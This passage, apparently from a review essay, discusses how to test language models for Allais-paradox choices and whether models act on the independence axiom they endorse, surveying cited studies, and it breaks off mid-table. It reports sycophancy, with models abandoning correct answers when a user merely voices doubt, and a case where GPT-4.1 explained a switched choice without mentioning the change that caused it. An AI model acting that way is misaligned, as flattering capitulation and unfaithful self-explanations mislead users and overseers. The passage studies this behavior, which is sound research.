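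Some of this movement may not be a mistake. By chance, a list of 20 draws at 33% odds will usually have a higher or lower share of wins. In the first pair, the 34% option would have the higher average in nearly half of all such lists, although its true expected value is lower. A model that averages the list correctly would then choose differently from a model that knows the odds, and both would be right given their information. Many models did come closer to expected value with 100 results than with 20, which is consistent with sampling error explaining part of the shift. An Allais test in this format should use lists with exact proportions, such as 33 wins in 100, to avoid this problem.

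Asking for an explanation also changed choices. Most conversational models came closer to expected value when asked to add a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a brief mathematical explanation often helped less. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from expected value with either kind. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, while two of the open reasoning models changed considerably when asked for mathematics. The prompt requested "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a conversational model may have given its answer before doing any mathematics, and the explanation could then only justify that answer. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the order matters.

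These results measure distance from expected value, not violations of independence, because none of the three pairs has the partner that would make it an Allais problem. The first is the second half of a common consequence problem, without the half in which 96 is certain. The second is the first half of a common ratio problem, without the half in which both probabilities are lower. A conversational model with a low correlation might be consistently cautious or responding to the order of the options and whether they were gains or losses. Ge and colleagues found that order and the gain or loss distinction had large effects on conversational models and little effect on reasoning models. Their comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains this difference.

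Ge and colleagues also estimated how each chooser weights probabilities, using a formula from prospect theory:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weights equal the stated probabilities. Values somewhat below 1 favour Allais choices, and values above 1 favour the opposite violation.

For GPT-5.1 and stated odds, the main estimate of γ is 0.81, which lies outside its reported 95% confidence interval of 1.14 to 1.22. A second version of the analysis gives 1.16. The mismatch probably arises because very different parameter values fit GPT-5.1's answers almost perfectly. With γ at 0.81, an 80% chance counts for 74% as much as certainty, and a 20% chance counts for 85% as much as a 25% chance, so the model would lean towards Allais choices. With γ at 1.16, the figures are 82% and 76%, and the model would lean towards the opposite choices. Three pairs of options are too few to distinguish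 between these values, so the published weights can't replace an Allais test.

### "Likely" in place of a percentage

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* examined how models interpret words that describe probability. In one experiment, models chose between two chances of winning $100, one stated as a percentage from 5% to 95% and the other described by a phrase such as "likely". The researchers took the percentage at which a model was equally willing to choose either option as its reading of the phrase. The table compares some of these readings with figures for people from earlier research.

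| Phrase | People | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 83% | Over 95% | Over 95% | Over 95% |
| Likely | 80% | Under 5% | 65% | 50% | 46% |
| Possible | 60% | Under 5% | 55% | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Unlikely | 25% | 20% | Under 5% | Under 5% | Under 5% |

The paper describes the ranking of the phrases as reliable across models, but Qwen2.5-7B ranked "unlikely" well above "likely". In an early trial, the same model preferred an option with a 15% chance of winning $100 to one that described winning $100 as "extremely certain".

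GPT-5-Mini is unlikely to take "possible" to mean less than 5%. A chooser who dislikes vague odds will accept a low stated chance to avoid them, as many people do in Ellsberg's problem, so the experiment cannot separate that dislike from the meaning of the word. In either case, replacing "80%" with "likely" may offer the model a much worse lottery.

In another experiment, five small open models chose between lotteries in which phrases replaced the numbers. Their choices and the fitted value of γ both changed. The paper concludes that probabilities with the same meaning can lead to different choices when stated in different ways. However, some phrases were not close in meaning to the numbers they replaced. Llama-3.1-8B rated every phrase in the list at 31% or higher, so even after rescaling, the phrase that replaced a 10% chance stood for about 26%. For Qwen2.5-32B, the replacement stood for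 about 32%.

Qwen2.5-14B is a better case, because its phrases came within three percentage points of the originals. Its γ rose from 0.90 with numbers to 1.74 with phrases in both options. With numbers, an 80% chance would count for 77% as much as certainty, and a 20% chance for 82% as much as a 25% chance. With phrases, those figures would be 81% and 66%. If these estimates are right, the model leaned towards Allais choices with numbers and towards the opposite violation with phrases. But the formula described its choices between numerical lotteries too poorly to meet the paper's standard, so the reversal is only suggestive. The researchers also told these models not to reason, which probably made them more sensitive to wording.

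Words for probability work better in an Allais test when they are attached to events. In the sculpture problem, the prompt could say that an inspection is likely, clear weather less likely and fog very rare, and then state what happens on each route in each case. Under the sure-thing principle, the chooser should ignore the inspection because both routes have the same outcome if it happens. This holds whatever the model takes "likely" to mean, provided that it interprets the word the same way in both versions.

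### A famous game with a cap

Changing the rules of a well-known problem can reveal a different method of answering. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The chance of winning 2ⁿ dollars is 1 in 2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite, but people will usually pay only a small amount to play.

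In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the game. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models named a finite amount, and the median was $10. The researchers then capped the game at 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars if none landed heads. The 20 tosses contribute $20 to the expected value and the final prize adds $1, for a total of $21. The researchers classified 26 of the 28 models as tracking this figure.

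For the same coin tosses, the capped game never pays more than the original. Yet the reported totals imply that at least eleven models offered more for the capped game. Someone who would pay $10 for the original and $21 for the capped game violates a more basic rule than independence.

Memory may explain the difference, since the original game is about three centuries old and texts on it report that people pay little to play. The capped game has no equally famous answer, so the models had to work one out. However, the original game also has no finite expected value to bid, and that alone might explain the difference. Huang and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations. When they had models calculate the original game's expected value before bidding, 23 of the 28 still made finite bids, so knowing the expected value does not always lead a model to act on it.

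Most of these models had written reasoning switched off and answered with a single number, so the results may not carry over to models that reason first. A single bid for a game also can't reveal an Allais preference. The results are more useful as a warning about predicting a model's choices from expected value. Most of the models bid the expected value when they could calculate it and used some other basis when they couldn't. The sculpture problem has no expected value to calculate either, so a model's good record on money lotteries may be a poor guide to how it will choose there.

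Huang and colleagues also had the models take the role of a farm produce sorter, a nurse or an IT manager. Depending on temperature, 22 to 24 of the 28 models did not raise their bids steadily as the job's income rose. Adding a detail to a story therefore does not guarantee that it will affect the choice.

### Splitting an outcome

People's choices can change when the same lottery is described differently. For example, an 11% chance of $25,000 can be described as a 10% chance of $25,000 plus a separate 1% chance of $25,000. This is called event splitting. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, tested it on 174 students at Rutgers University.

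In the problem with a certain option, students chose between $25,000 for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of a larger prize, an 89% chance of $25,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the problem without a certain option, they chose between an 11% chance of $25,000 and a 10% chance of the larger prize. Weber adjusted the larger prize after each choice to find the amount that made the student indifferent. Independence requires this amount to be the same in both problems, but for a student with an Allais preference it is higher in the problem with the certain option.

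Weber then split the outcomes in two ways. One made the shared part easy to see by listing every option as a 10% chance, a 1% chance and an 89% chance. The other made it harder to see in the problem where neither option is certain, by dividing one option's 11% chance of $25,000 into 5% and 6%, and the other option's 90% chance of nothing into two chances of 45%.

| Pattern | Unsplit | Split to show the shared part | Split to hide it |
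|---|---|---|---|
| Allais | 44% | 30% | 28% |
| Opposite violation | 12% | 22% | 38% |
| Consistent | 44% | 49% | 35% |

On average, the Allais effect disappeared under both splits, even the one where the shared part was hard to see, so Weber concludes that the splitting itself removed it. She suggests that people may prefer an option with more ways to win and fewer ways to lose. Splitting gives the safer option two winning lines and the gamble two losing ones. An earlier experiment by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum partly fits this account, because the effect disappeared when he split only the safer option but survived when he split only the gamble.

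When the split hid the shared part, the share of students whose choices were consistent with expected utility fell from 44% to 35%. Weber also says that this split made choices much more consistent with expected utility, but that is true only of the average. Allais violations became less common and the opposite violations became more common, so the two roughly cancelled out. A researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the students had started to follow the axiom.

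A language model that computes expected values should be unaffected by the split, because adding 10% and 1% is easy. A model that answers immediately might respond to the number of winning lines, as people seem to. Any story that describes what happens in each possible event also splits the outcomes. If a model makes fewer Allais choices about the sculpture than about money, the cause could therefore be the story or the extra lines.

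Each disguised pair therefore needs a matching pair of undisguised money lotteries, with the same percentages, divided into the same number of lines and listed in the same order. The researcher finds the value of k at which the model is undecided in each of the four problems. Suppose k is 30 in both money problems, but 32 in the sculpture problem with a guaranteed arrival and 27 in the one without. The model then follows independence when the choice looks like a lottery and has an Allais preference when it looks like a shipping decision. If the gap is the same in the money problems as in the sculpture problems, the story has made no difference, and the model has an Allais preference in both settings.

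## Does a model's endorsement of a principle predict its choices?

Among the people Nielsen and Rehbeck tested, accepting the independence axiom hardly predicted obeying it. A language model's endorsement could be an even weaker predictor, because the model may be imitating the many defences of the axiom in its training data. But it could just as well be a stronger one, because a model can recall the axiom and check a choice against it in seconds.

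As of October 2026, no published study seems to have asked models whether they accept independence and then tested the same models' choices between lotteries, though a recent or little-known one may exist. Tak and colleagues tested such choices, but they told the models to maximise money, which leaves little room for a principle to affect their choices. The closest evidence is about other concepts and principles, and how much it helps depends on what "endorsing" the axiom means.

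### Three kinds of endorsement

A model can explain the axiom correctly, say that a rational chooser should obey it, or say that its own choices should obey it. It can do one of these without doing the others. Allais, for example, understood the axiom and rejected it. A model could also say that a rational chooser should obey the axiom but that it should itself choose as its user would, even if that user values certainty for its own sake.

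| What the model endorses | Sample question |
|---|---|
| An explanation | What does the independence axiom require? Does this pair of choices break it? |
| A rule for rational choosers | Suppose someone prefers L to M. Should a rational person also prefer a coin toss between L and N to a coin toss between M and N, whatever N is? |
| A rule for itself | Suppose you prefer L to M. Should you also choose a coin toss between L and N over a coin toss between M and N, whatever N is? |

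A correct explanation covers every lottery N and every mixing proportion, and doesn't confuse the axiom with the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The other two sample questions leave out the axiom's name because a model might otherwise answer based on the axiom's reputation. Asking them again with the name included would show how much that reputation affects the answers.

One wording is not enough to establish whether a model endorses a principle. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about each general principle in 11 wordings and measured support as the share of favourable answers. GPT-4.1 agreed in 10 of 11 wordings that pay should reflect what employees contribute, but disagreed when the question referred to their "individual input".

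In that example, "yes" counted as support in all 11 wordings. A model that answers "yes" 90% of the time, whatever the question, would appear to endorse the principle 90% of the time. If half the wordings instead asked whether it is ever reasonable to break the principle, the same model would score 50%.

Gu and colleagues also had no control rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck's reversed axiom, which they used with people, would work here, but a model may recognise it as a trick. A subtler control changes one letter of the axiom, so that someone who prefers L to M should prefer a coin toss between L and N to one between M and P, whatever N and P are. This rule is absurd if N is nothing and P is a million dollars, but a careless reader could mistake it for the axiom.

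A researcher could also ask whether a model accepts Allais's exception, that someone may reasonably take a guaranteed prize yet choose the riskier option when nothing is guaranteed. A model that agrees with both the exception and the axiom has not accepted the axiom as a rule without exceptions, so its Allais choices would be less surprising.

Some models give neutral answers when asked about general principles. In *Alignment Revisited*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on about 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts required a choice, and Gu and colleagues left it out of their comparison. It did choose in the concrete cases. Excluding such models removes much of the group that doesn't endorse the principle, and endorsers need to be compared with that group. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) criticises forced choices between two answers for mixing a model's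 genuine preferences with other influences. Offering a neutral option and reporting those answers separately would avoid both problems.

Another option is a rating scale. *Value Leakage* (2026) asks models to rate activities from 0 to 100, with instructions such as "Give your own preference for the activity." But in one wording it asks how much the model would like the user to do the activity, and in another how much the model would enjoy it. In a test of the independence axiom, the same change in wording would turn a question about the model's own choices into one about someone else's.

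### Explaining a concept and applying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether models can use the concepts they define. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then classified examples, wrote examples that met extra conditions, and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

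Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also got 27.5% of the classification answers wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where guessing, which is wrong half the time, scores 1.

Game theory is the closest of the three subjects to lotteries, because its answers follow from definitions and numbers. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, misclassified 9% of the game theory examples, while the others misclassified between 18% and 27%. When asked to write examples, DeepSeek-R1 failed 63% of the time. However, some of these tasks added conditions unrelated to the concept, such as requiring every number in a payoff table to be different, so a model could presumably fail them without misunderstanding the concept.

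The psychology results are weaker evidence, although one of the concepts, the pseudocertainty effect, is closely related to Allais's problem. The effect is treating a prize as certain when it still depends on an earlier stage of chance. Mancoridis and colleagues tested the models on psychological concepts using posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each writer showed a particular bias, and their majority view counted as the correct answer. The models disagreed with 31% to 41% of these answers. DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate model on game theory, tied for the least accurate here, which suggests that some of the answers were debatable.

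Mancoridis and colleagues call these failures "potemkins" and argue that a person who could define the concept wouldn't make them. They support this with examples but did not give people the same tasks. The argument fails for choices between lotteries, because Savage formulated the sure-thing principle and still made the Allais choices, which violate it. A model that explains independence and then violates it has therefore not shown an inhuman kind of misunderstanding. Failing to recognise a violation after explaining the axiom would be better evidence of misunderstanding, because Savage saw the conflict once he compared his answers.

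A second experiment tested whether nine models were consistent with themselves. Each model wrote true and false examples of each concept and, in a separate query, judged whether its own examples were true. On game theory, GPT-4o's judgements conflicted with the intended labels 44% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The three reasoning models' judgements conflicted less than 5% of the time. But self-consistency doesn't prove understanding, since Qwen2-VL's judgements conflicted only 3% of the time, yet it failed every game theory writing task for which it had given a correct definition.

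The method would transfer easily to lotteries. A researcher could ask a model to write one pair of choices that breaks independence and one that doesn't, then show it each pair in a fresh conversation and ask whether the pair breaks independence. All the models in *Potemkin Understanding* have successors, and the reasoning models' results suggest that current ones would do well on textbook problems. It is much less clear how well they would do on the two routes for a sculpture. A few correct answers also wouldn't show that a model can apply the axiom reliably, since Mancoridis and colleagues found that requiring several correct classifications as well as a correct definition improved later performance only modestly.

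### General principles and particular choices

*Alignment Revisited* comes closer to the second kind of endorsement. Gu and colleagues asked the models general questions, then gave them concrete cases in fresh conversations. For each principle, they measured the absolute difference between the share of general answers that favoured it and the share of concrete choices that did. On the six questions about risk, the average difference was 0.466 for GPT-4.1 and 0.260 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question, the difference for GPT-4.1 was 1, meaning that the model favoured a principle in every general answer but never followed it in its concrete choices.

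Some of the difference between the two shares is due to chance, because each of the six questions had only six or seven concrete versions (39 in total). If a model favoured a principle 80% of the time in both settings and each answer were an independent draw, the two shares would still differ by about 0.16 on average. Averaging over questions doesn't cancel these errors, because the size of a difference can't be negative. GPT-4.1's figure is well above 0.16, but Gemini's is much weaker evidence of a real difference than it looks.

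Other differences may not be contradictions. In one case, the model chose between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. These have the same expected value, so a model that has described itself as risk-neutral can take either. A second version added that most players had recently chosen the gamble. A risk-neutral model that then switched would have used other players' choices to break a tie, without violating any principle.

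The moral cases have a similar problem. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians. When swerving would hit two people instead, the model chose not to swerve. Gu and colleagues counted this as a departure from the principle, although the general question had asked only about sacrificing one life.

Another general question was whether people put attractiveness above income when choosing a partner. This is about how people behave, so answering yes is not an endorsement in any of the three senses. A model that answers yes and then picks the partner with the higher income hasn't contradicted itself.

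Independence has an advantage over these principles because it states exactly which cases it covers. But a single choice can't violate it, so researchers can't just count the lottery choices that match the rule. They have to compare a model's endorsement rate with the gap between its choices in two related problems, after accounting for noise and order effects.

### A model's own preferences

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tests whether models act on the preferences they state. The team asked five leading models, which the paper does not name, which of two entities they would prefer, for every possible pair of 72 entities that could receive donations. They then built a ranking from each model's answers. Asking the model to rank 36 of the entities directly gave almost the same order, with correlations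 of 0.91 to 0.92.

The researchers then tested the models' behaviour in separate queries, without telling them to act on their preferences.

| Behaviour | Relation to stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to support | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five models |
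| Reading questions, with donations for correct answers | Slightly better for preferred entities in two models, the reverse in one, no clear relation in two |
| Multi-step research and computer security tasks | No detectable relation |

Even where a model answered more reading questions correctly for the entities it preferred, the difference was less than one percentage point. The multi-step tasks used only ten entities per model, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

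The donation results probably overstate how well endorsing independence would predict lottery choices, because they compare answers to two very similar questions. A model that says it prefers one entity to another has nearly answered the question of which one a user should support. Endorsing independence doesn't answer any lottery question, since it leaves open whether to gamble. To act on the endorsement, the model has to identify when the rule applies and give matching answers in two separate conversations, without seeing either question while answering the other.

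Two other papers give further reason to doubt that endorsement predicts choice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between preferences and behaviour in seven models, even though their preferences were very orderly. A single ranking fitted to each model's choices between outcomes predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict the outcomes of games. The most consistent errors concerned the model's own payoff, which is the payoff usually at stake in lottery problems.

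Slama and colleagues kept written reasoning to a minimum to measure the models' immediate responses. Reasoning could easily matter more for lotteries. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models chose almost perfectly rationally when they wrote out their reasoning, but made noisy choices and sometimes ignored the probabilities when they didn't. If a researcher lets a model reason about the axiom but requires an immediate lottery choice, a gap between the model's endorsement and its choice may only reflect that difference.

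### Four explanations of a gap

Suppose a model says its own choices should satisfy independence, rejects the control rules, and then reliably makes Allais choices in disguised problems. There are at least four possible explanations, which call for different tests. Asking the model why it made those choices is not a good test. When Gu and colleagues changed only the person choosing a partner, from a man (Peter) to a woman (Kate), GPT-4.1 switched from the more attractive candidate to the one with the higher income. It explained the choice by compatibility and never mentioned the change.

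A model may be able to recite the independence axiom without being able to tell which choices it rules out. If so, it should also mislabel other people's violations. A researcher can test this by showing the model pairs of choices, half of them violations, and asking which ones break the axiom. The violations should include the reverse of the Allais pattern as well as the pattern itself, because the model might have learned to associate only the famous pattern with the axiom. A model that labels choices between money lotteries correctly but mislabels equivalent choices between shipping routes can apply the axiom but has trouble translating the story into lotteries.

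**The model may not apply the rule without a cue.** It labels violations correctly when asked, but nothing in a question about a sculpture points to independence. If so, stating the rule before the choice should bring the model's choices into line with it. Gu and colleagues favour a related explanation of their own results, in which the details of a case lead the model to apply a different principle.

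A reminder can also bring a model's choices into line with the axiom only because models tend to follow whatever is in the prompt. Mikaelson and colleagues found that in some of their scenarios, including one on farming policy, most of the instability came from adding a sentence of the form "your goal is to maximize X". That sentence gives the model a new goal, whereas a reminder of the axiom should only state the rule. The researcher can test for prompt-following by also trying a reminder of the control rule. If the model obeys that too, it is following the prompt, and the effect of the axiom reminder is not evidence about its earlier endorsement.

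**The model may be repeating textbook opinion.** If so, its endorsement reflects what decision theorists usually write and doesn't affect its choices. The model would label violations correctly, but reminding it of the axiom would change its choices little. Its endorsement might also weaken if the question left out the axiom's name and put the rule in unfamiliar words. Slama and colleagues suggest something similar for donations, where learned associations could make a model's rankings consistent but have little effect on how hard it works.

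A reminder of the axiom might also fail because the model treats an outcome, such as a bridge closure, as something to avoid no matter what. Rewording had little effect when Mikaelson and colleagues used such scenarios, and a reminder may have just as little. The researcher should therefore try scenarios without such outcomes before concluding that the model's endorsement has no influence on its choices.

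**The model counts regret as part of the outcome.** *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) formalizes this defence using the $4,000 and $3,000 problem. A model that evaluates outcomes this way could endorse the axiom and make Allais choices without inconsistency.

Suppose a chooser values money at its face value but feels regret when the other option would have paid more. Missing out on d dollars feels as bad as losing d²/4,000 dollars, so missing out on $1,000 is as bad as losing $250, missing out on $3,000 is as bad as losing $2,250, and missing out on $4,000 is as bad as losing $4,000. The first problem offers $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. To this chooser, the gamble is worth $3,200 − 0.2 × $2,250 = $2,750, and the sure option is worth $3,000 − 0.8 × $250 = $2,800.

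If the two options in the reduced problem use separate draws, someone who picks the $3,000 option could win nothing when the gamble would have paid $4,000. But the options could share one draw from a hundred tickets, with both winning on tickets 1 to 20 and only the $3,000 option winning on tickets 21 to 25. Anyone who loses with the $3,000 option would then have lost with the gamble too.

| Problem | Value of the $4,000 gamble | Value of the $3,000 option | Choice |
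|---|---|---|---|
| 80% against certainty | $2,750 | $2,800 | $3,000 option |
| 20% against 25%, separate draws | $350 | $137.50 | $4,000 gamble |
| 20% against 25%, one shared draw | $687.50 | $700 | $3,000 option |

A chooser who avoids regret makes Allais choices with separate draws but not with a shared one. If regret explains a model's choices, switching to a shared draw should therefore stop the Allais choices. But a shared draw also makes the common part of the two options easy to see, which could remind the model of the axiom. Giving the model a reminder while keeping the draws separate helps distinguish the two explanations. The reminder should make the model's choices follow the axiom if the model had overlooked the axiom, but not if it is avoiding regret.

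| Explanation | Labels violations correctly? | Effect of a reminder | Effect of a shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misapplies the concept | No | Small or erratic | Small or erratic |
| Rule doesn't come to mind | Yes | Closes the gap | May close the gap |
| Repeats textbook opinion | Yes | Small | Small |
| Counts regret | Yes, if told that outcomes are amounts of money | Small | Closes the gap |

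Real results may well be less clear-cut than the table. A model could make regret-avoiding choices in some runs and fail to take the rule into account in others. A reminder of the rule would then close only part of the gap.

### Endorsing or not, violating or not

Testing whether endorsement predicts choices requires both models that endorse the axiom and models that don't. If 19 of 20 models endorse it and 10 of those 19 violate it, the one remaining model is too few to tell whether violations are more common without endorsement. Most current models may well endorse independence. If so, the comparison would need to include neutral models, or models whose endorsement varies with the wording.

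A model that endorses the independence axiom and makes choices consistent with it may be following the axiom or only maximising expected value. Even where expected value can't explain its choices, a fixed degree of caution could. If the model's choices changed when it dropped its endorsement, that would be stronger evidence that the endorsement affects them.

If a model endorses the axiom and violates it, its endorsement is a poor guide to its choices, at least in the kind of problem tested. The violation is a mistake by the model's own standards if the model overlooked the axiom, but it may not be if the model counts regret as part of an outcome and also did so when it endorsed the axiom.

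If a model rejects the axiom and violates it, its choices may reflect Allais's view. This is more plausible if the choices fit the model's stated reasons. If the stated reason is that certainty is worth paying for, but the model gambles only when the alternative is certain, its choices contradict that reason. Andrews proposes penalising models in training when their choices violate such axioms, but accepts that some departures from expected utility may be reasonable.

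Finally, a model can reject the axiom and still obey it without contradiction. Allais argued only that a rational person may violate independence. A model could agree with him and still satisfy the axiom because it has no particular preference for certainty.

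## Do arguments for or against Allais choices change what models choose?

Slovic and Tversky showed people an argument against the choices they had just made and let them choose again. No published study seems to have done this with a language model, using one argument for the independence axiom and another for breaking it. In related experiments, researchers have given a model a rule to reason from, described human biases and told it to avoid them, or just asked whether it was sure. Models often change their answers in these experiments, so a change after reading Savage's argument for the axiom would be weak evidence that the argument had convinced the model.

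### GPT-4 and the Ellsberg urn

The closest experiment is in the second half of the paper in which Nobandegani and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Allais's problems. It used a problem that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The chooser draws one ball and can win $100.

| | Option A wins on | Chance with A | Option B wins on | Chance with B |
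|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red | 1/3 | Yellow | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Second choice | Red or black | Between 1/3 and 1 | Yellow or black | 2/3 |

A black ball loses under both options in the first choice and wins under both in the second. Under the sure-thing principle, the chooser should therefore ignore it and take A both times or B both times. In the human data that Nobandegani and colleagues cite, about 60% of people took A in the first choice and 72% took B in the second, the option with known odds in each case. GPT-4 also chose A and then B.

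In the second choice, GPT-4 wrongly claimed that B offered a higher chance of winning because it always had 60 winning balls. A has more than 60 if the urn holds more than 30 black balls. Nobandegani and colleagues therefore hesitate to say that GPT-4 was avoiding unknown odds, although its choices suggest it was.

They then added what they call the invariance principle to the prompt. Under this principle, a chooser can safely remove any event that two options share. GPT-4 removed the black ball from the second choice, which left red against yellow, and took red. It also took red in the first choice, so its answers were now consistent.

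GPT-4 still preferred known odds. It explained that 30 of the 90 balls were certainly red, whereas there might be fewer yellow ones. The principle had only made the second choice identical to the first, and GPT-4 answered both the same way.

If black and yellow are equally likely, the change also left GPT-4's expected winnings unchanged, because both options win a third of the time in the first choice and two thirds of the time in the second. A chooser who maximises expected value therefore has no reason to prefer either option, and even a weak influence could determine the choice. Raising the prize on the less attractive option by a few dollars would show how much GPT-4 would give up in expected winnings to follow the principle.

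Nobandegani and colleagues mention several limitations. GPT-4's answers varied between runs even at temperature zero, although it made each reported choice more often than chance would explain. Its reasoning was faulty in some runs. Its training data may have included both Allais's and Ellsberg's problems.

The researchers wanted to make models more rational, and they suggest listing independence and other principles in the prompt. For that purpose, the model only has to follow the principles. But the prompt gave GPT-4 the principle as a premise, with no argument for it, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 found it convincing. GPT-4 would give the same answers whether it accepted the principle or just reasoned from whatever the prompt stated.

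It would have helped to give GPT-4 the opposite premise too. A defender of the usual human choices could point out that adding black to yellow turns an unknown chance into a known one of two thirds, so the shared event does matter. If GPT-4 had gone back to A and then B after reading this, the simpler explanation for both results would be that it goes along with whichever premise it is given.

### Instructions to be rational

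In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tried several corrections on twelve models from 2022 to 2024, all now outdated. They used six questions about preferences, none of them an Allais problem, and tested the two longer corrections on only three of them, all about gambles. Their four benchmark models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. On Ellsberg's related problem, each of these four preferred the known odds in all 100 of its answers.

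| Text added to the prompt | Questions | Compared with | Change in rational answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Think of yourself as a rational investor" who uses expected utility | Six | No added text | Up 4.3 points |
| The role of an ordinary retail investor | Six | No added text | Down 3.9 points |
| Rational role and four steps for calculating expected utility | Three | Rational role alone | No reliable change |
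| Rational role, a summary of prospect theory and an instruction to avoid its mistakes | Three | Rational role alone | Down about 29 points |

The only correction that worked was the single sentence about a rational investor, and its effect was small, averaging 4.3 points. Most models may have improved slightly, or a few may have changed completely. Twelve models and six questions make 72 combinations, and three of them switching from never rational to always rational would produce about that average. This is quite possible, since the four benchmark models gave the same type of answer all 100 times in 18 of their 24 combinations.

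The summary of prospect theory lowered the share of rational answers. Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. Three questions are too few to show how the summary would affect answers to others. The definition of a rational answer was also rather narrow. One question offered a sure amount or an even gamble with the same expected value, described first as a gain and then as a loss. Taking the sure amount both times counted as rational, but taking the gamble both times did not, although a chooser who enjoys risk could do that and still follow expected utility. This definition doesn't explain the whole drop, because answers that matched the typical human mistake rose by about 20 points.

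Another possible explanation is that the model copied the behavior the summary described. The summary described at some length how people choose, beginning with their preference for certainty, and only its last sentence told the model not to do the same. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B the abstracts of papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. One paper estimated that people give losses 1.96 times the weight of gains, another 1.31 times and a third 1.07 times. The models' own loss aversion followed the estimate in the abstract they were given, even when it called loss aversion a bias.

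The prompt also told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of them may have just been following that instruction. In another experiment, which did not have this problem, Yechiam and Tarabeih described two invented currencies of equal value and told the models that people preferred one of them. The models then preferred it too, but less so when choosing it meant accepting a smaller amount.

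An argument in an Allais test should therefore not report what most people choose. Many textbook arguments for the axiom begin by reporting this, and a model might copy the choices that the argument is meant to discourage.

### Changing an answer under challenge

A model may also change its answer because the user seems to doubt it, a common behavior that researchers call sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which asking "Are you sure?" led chat models to drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording.

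Some of these changes are improvements. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions and answered every reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on general knowledge questions.

| Room for the second reply | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | Down 1.3 points (could be chance) |
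| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | Up 5.7 points |

With enough room to reason, the model corrected many of its mistakes although the user had given it no new information. This matters for a test of arguments. Suppose a model violates independence in a share v of problems, and that a request to reconsider corrects a share c of the violations and turns a share k of the consistent answers into violations. Afterwards the share of violations is

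v(1 − c) + (1 − v)k

If lottery answers changed at the rates in the second row, a model that began with 60% violations would end with about 40%. A researcher who showed the model Savage's argument but never tested a bare request would attribute the whole 20-point drop to the argument.

Other models might not improve in this way. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. It used short factual questions, on which more reasoning is little help if the model lacks the relevant fact. An Allais problem contains all the information needed to answer it, so reconsidering may help more.

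The tone of a reply is a poor guide to whether the model has changed its answer, so researchers should score the final choice. When OLMo-2 7B wrote full-length replies, it opened 80% of them with a concession such as "You're right", but Lee found that it dropped only about 20% of its correct answers.

Objections sway models much more when they name an answer than when they only express doubt. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often models give in to objections. Only some of its objections name the answer the user prefers. Adding a named answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the objection. Moving the instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question, with slightly different wording, raised the rate of giving in by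 19 points for one small model and lowered it by 8 for another.

These experiments all use questions with a correct answer, so a researcher can tell when a model has corrected a mistake and when it has abandoned a correct answer. A researcher can't classify changes in Allais choices this way without first siding with Savage or Allais, but can compare the effects of arguments for and against those choices.

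### Arguments on both sides

*Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) made such a comparison with 62 political statements. Four models rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), either with no argument or with one for or against it. The table gives their average ratings when the argument was part of the original question.

| Model | No argument | Argument for | Argument against |
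|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | 0.39 | −1.04 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | 0.79 | −0.58 |
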